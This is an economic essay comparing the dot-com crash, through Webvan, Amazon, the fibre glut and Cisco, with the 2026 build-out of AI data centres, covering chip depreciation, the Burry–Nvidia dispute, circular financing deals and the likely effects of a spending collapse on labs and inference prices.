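Webvan delivered groceries ordered online. It raised and spent over a billion dollars before going bankrupt in 2001. *Was Webvan the Hindenburg of the dot-com era?* (2013), by the logistics consultancy Groenewout, compares Webvan's plan for an average order with what happened.

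| Per order | Plan | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $100 | $115 |
| Groceries | $70 | just under $80 |
| Picking the order | $10 | $27 |
| Delivery | $10 | almost $20 |
| Customer service | none | $10 |
| Result | $10 profit | loss of about $20 |

Computing doesn't appear in the table, so cheaper servers could hardly have saved Webvan. The company had counted on machinery to lower its picking costs by making its staff ten times as productive, but the machines handled fewer than half of the items.

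More sales would have helped, because the warehouses ran at about half their capacity. If the whole picking cost had been fixed, doubling the orders would have cut it to $13.50 per order and left a loss of about $6.50 on each. Delivery costs would also have needed to fall, but trucks made only 2.2 to 2.4 deliveries an hour, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Webvan was more optimistic, saying that its Oakland warehouse would break even before depreciation and interest at 3,300 to 3,500 slightly larger orders a day. The warehouse handled 2,350 a day in late 2000 (Springer, 2000, *WEBVAN MISSES GOAL, STOCK FALLS TO NEW LOW*).

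Webvan also tried raising its delivery charge and minimum order, which customers disliked. It failed because it had too few orders and each one cost too much to pick and deliver. *Application of POM to e‐business* (Starr, 2003) likewise found that Webvan's operating costs were far out of line with good practice.

Amazon survived mainly because its sales grew faster than its fixed costs. Sales rose from $1.64 billion in 1999 to $2.76 billion in 2000, and gross margin rose from 18 to 24 per cent. By the last quarter of 2000, its operating loss, before some expenses, was 6 per cent of sales, down from 26 per cent a year earlier. Amazon also had time to keep improving because it had raised money through a bond issue in early 2000. *Jeff Bezos' 2000 letter to shareholders* (Bezos, 2001) reports $1.1 billion in cash and securities. Pets.com, in which Amazon had invested, needed more money when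 internet companies could no longer raise it on the markets, and shut down.

Bezos expected cheaper technology to help Amazon mostly by attracting customers. He wrote that bandwidth per dollar was doubling every nine months, so in five years Amazon could use 60 times as much per customer for the same cost, though at that rate the figure would be about 100 times. He planned to spend the saving on a better website, much as AI labs spend theirs on better models. Amazon could afford this because bandwidth cost it little compared with the goods it sold.

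Uber was founded long after the crash, but people often mention it in the same argument. Sevilla and colleagues use it to show that investors will accept years of losses from a growing company, and give its accumulated deficit as $32.5 billion before its first profitable year, 2023. Uber reported a deficit of $32.8 billion at the end of 2022. A fall in the value of its stakes in other companies accounted for $7.0 billion of its loss that year, so underpriced rides don't explain the whole deficit.

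Uber's operating result improved by $2.9 billion in 2023, to a profit of $1.1 billion. Revenue minus the direct cost of earning it rose by $2.6 billion, and other expenses fell by $0.3 billion. Customers made 24 per cent more trips, while the average value of a trip, including food deliveries and freight, fell by about 3 per cent. Most of the improvement that year therefore came from growth in sales. Higher fares may have mattered more earlier, when Uber was reducing its discounts.

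OpenAI's operating losses for 2025 and the first and third quarters of 2026 alone total $43.7 billion, more than Uber's whole deficit. Its revenue is also growing much faster than Uber's did in 2023. But Uber spent less than 9 per cent of its revenue on research that year, a far smaller share than OpenAI spends, so most of its extra gross profit could go towards other expenses.

### What idle hardware is worth

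During the fibre glut, prices fell and capacity went unused, whereas accelerator rents rose for most of 2026 because customers couldn't get enough chips. A glut on the scale of 2001 is therefore unlikely at the moment. But much of the demand comes from labs that pay partly with investors' money, so a fall in investment could quickly leave chips idle. The owners' losses would then depend on how much value the chips lost before demand recovered.

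An asset is worth what it can still earn. Ignoring interest:

value left = cost × (earnings in its remaining years ÷ earnings over its whole life)

The next table applies this to $100 million of equipment that stands idle for its first three years. The engineering life of fibre was 25 or 30 years, but a market researcher told Hardy that carriers might want it to last 10 or 15 years before they added new cable, so the table also includes a 12-year life.

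| Useful life | Value left if yearly earnings are steady | Value left if they fall 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years (accelerators) | $40m | $21m |
| 12 years (fibre, replaced early) | $75m | $33m |
| 25 years (fibre, full life) | $88m | $34m |

If earnings stay steady, the fibre with a 25-year life keeps more than twice as much of its value as the accelerators do. A long life helps much less when earnings fall quickly. Odlyzko made a similar point about undersea capacity, which carriers sold on 25-year contracts. If a customer's traffic doubled every year, the link would be too small to be worth using after about three years.

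Carriers could also upgrade old fibre with new equipment. Better software can make an old accelerator more productive, but it can't add memory bandwidth.

Buildings and power connections last much longer than chips. A gigawatt of capacity can run about 480,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which fill 6,700 racks. At the price of the older GB200 rack, these would cost $22 billion. Nvidia's Huang puts the total cost of a gigawatt at about $50 billion, so chips and racks make up at least two-fifths of it. Networking equipment also ages quickly. Only the rest, mainly buildings and electrical systems, would still be useful to a buyer a decade after a crash.

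### Burry, Nvidia and the life of a chip

Depreciation spreads the cost of an accelerator over its expected life. Suppose a cloud company buys $60 billion of accelerators and expects them to last six years. It records an expense of $10 billion a year. If they last only three, the expense should have been $20 billion a year, so the company has overstated its profit by $10 billion in each of those years. It must then write off the remaining $30 billion, although the cash it spent is the same either way.

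In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the US housing market before 2008, accused the large cloud companies of making this mistake. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to The Dig. He compared the situation to that of Cisco, which sold network equipment, at the peak of the dot-com bubble. Cisco survived the crash, but its shares took about 25 years to return to their peak.

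Nvidia responded in a memo to Wall Street analysts. It argued that customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because the chips last that long, and that A100s from 2020 were still heavily used and valuable well beyond the two or three years critics claimed, The American Bazaar reports. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that A100s the company had shipped six years earlier were "still running at full utilization", according to Oninvest's *Nvidia responds to investor criticism from 'Downgrade Game' investor*. Burry stood by his analysis, Bloomberg's *Burry Defends His Nvidia Criticism as Company Pushes Back* (2025) reports.

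CoreWeave, which rents out accelerators, supported Nvidia. According to Duprey (2026), in *Was Michael Burry Right About AI Stocks for the Wrong Reason?*, it pointed to five-year customer contracts and resale values of 95 per cent for older chips such as the A100 and H100. That figure can't be typical of H100 rents, which in September 2026 were still less than half their 2023 level. But a long contract protects CoreWeave from such falls as long as the customer can pay.

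Continued use shows that a chip earns more than it costs to run, but not how much more. An owner will rent out an old chip for anything above the cost of electricity and upkeep, even if that rent would never have repaid the purchase price. Rents in 2026 are better evidence for Nvidia's position, because four-year-old H100s were earning good money and their rents were rising. So far, those rents suggest that two or three years is too short an estimate of a chip's useful life.

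These rents also reflect the shortage. In September an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour, about half the $6.75 charged for a B200. SemiAnalysis estimates that a chip similar to the B200 costs about $1.86 an hour to own and run. If plentiful supply pushed the B200's rent down to that level and the ratio between the two rents stayed the same, the H100 would rent for about 90 cents an hour. For the similar chip, everything except buying the rack costs about 81 cents an hour. An H100 uses less power, so it would probably still be worth running, but its rent would cover little of its purchase price. Burry could therefore be right about chips bought in 2026 if the shortage ends early in their lives.

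### Who is paying for the build-out

US investment in communications equipment rose from about $62 billion in 1996 to $135 billion in 2000 and then fell for several quarters, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's *AI会重蹈互联网泡沫覆辙吗？* (2026). Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone planned to spend more than $740 billion in 2026. That is more even relative to the US economy, which is about three times as large in dollars as it was in 2000.

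The companies investing in AI, however, are much stronger than the dot-com firms were. Many dot-com firms depended on selling new shares, so a sharp fall in prices could leave them without money. Ifeng argues that Microsoft, Google and Amazon can fund AI from established businesses and delay projects if returns disappoint. But by October 2026, according to The Next Web, the building boom had pushed Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, into negative free cash flow, meaning their capital spending exceeded the cash from their operations. Ifeng also cites a European Central Bank estimate that large American technology companies could spend $5.5 trillion in total by 2030.

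Debt is growing throughout the industry, and some of it links suppliers to their customers. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), by two economists at the International Monetary Fund, describes 14 such "circular" deals since 2023. AI companies received about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, and committed $1.4 trillion of future revenue in exchange. The financing covers about two-thirds of the commitments, so the rest must come from customers or new investors.

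Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a lab that then orders $15 billion of chips. If the lab's sales disappoint, it cancels some of the order, and the chip maker loses both those chip sales and much of its investment. Anyone who lent against the order may also lose money. *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026) reports Wu's warning of a "triple whammy" from these deals.

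Equipment makers took similar risks in the dot-com years. Lucent lent phone companies billions of dollars to buy its equipment, and many of them could not repay the loans. In 2025, Nvidia replied to Burry that its strategic investments were a small fraction of its revenue and that AI startups raised most of their money elsewhere. Its guarantees for cloud customers now expose it to more risk than those investments alone.

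### If AI spending collapsed

Shareholders in the labs would probably lose the most, along with the owners of, and lenders to, companies like CoreWeave that borrowed to buy chips. Nvidia would lose sales and might have to pay on its guarantees. The large cloud companies would write off a lot of equipment but could survive on income from their other businesses.

Labs with cash would have the best chance of surviving, as Amazon did. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026 and was already close to breaking even, though it has promised to spend about 11 times that amount on computing. OpenAI is more exposed, because by its own forecasts it would run out of money before the end of 2027.

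Customers would gain, and so would companies able to buy or rent chips at the new prices. An owner who can't recover the purchase price will accept any rent above running costs. The table shows how this would affect the cost of serving Kimi K2.6 on a fully used rack that produces 72,000 output tokens a second.

| Hourly price of a chip | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| $8.92 (short-term B200 rent, early December 2026) | $2.48 |
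| $1.86 (full cost of owning and running a similar chip) | $0.52 |
| $0.81 (the same cost without the purchase of the rack) | $0.23 |

Only a company that rents by the hour would get the full 11-fold saving, though one with a long lease might persuade the owner to renegotiate.

The low prices would also not last as long as cheap bandwidth did. Nobody would buy new accelerators while rents were below the full cost of owning them, so supply would shrink as the old ones wore out within about five years. Growing demand might push rents up before then, as it did after the H100's price collapsed in 2024.

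A crash would probably slow the rest of the decline in costs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms make a given capability about 3.2 times cheaper every year, so an 11-fold fall in rents equals about two years of that progress. Labs short of money would cut the research that produces these improvements. Inference would therefore be very cheap for a few years after a collapse, especially for companies that host existing open-weight models, but could later cost more than if the spending had continued.
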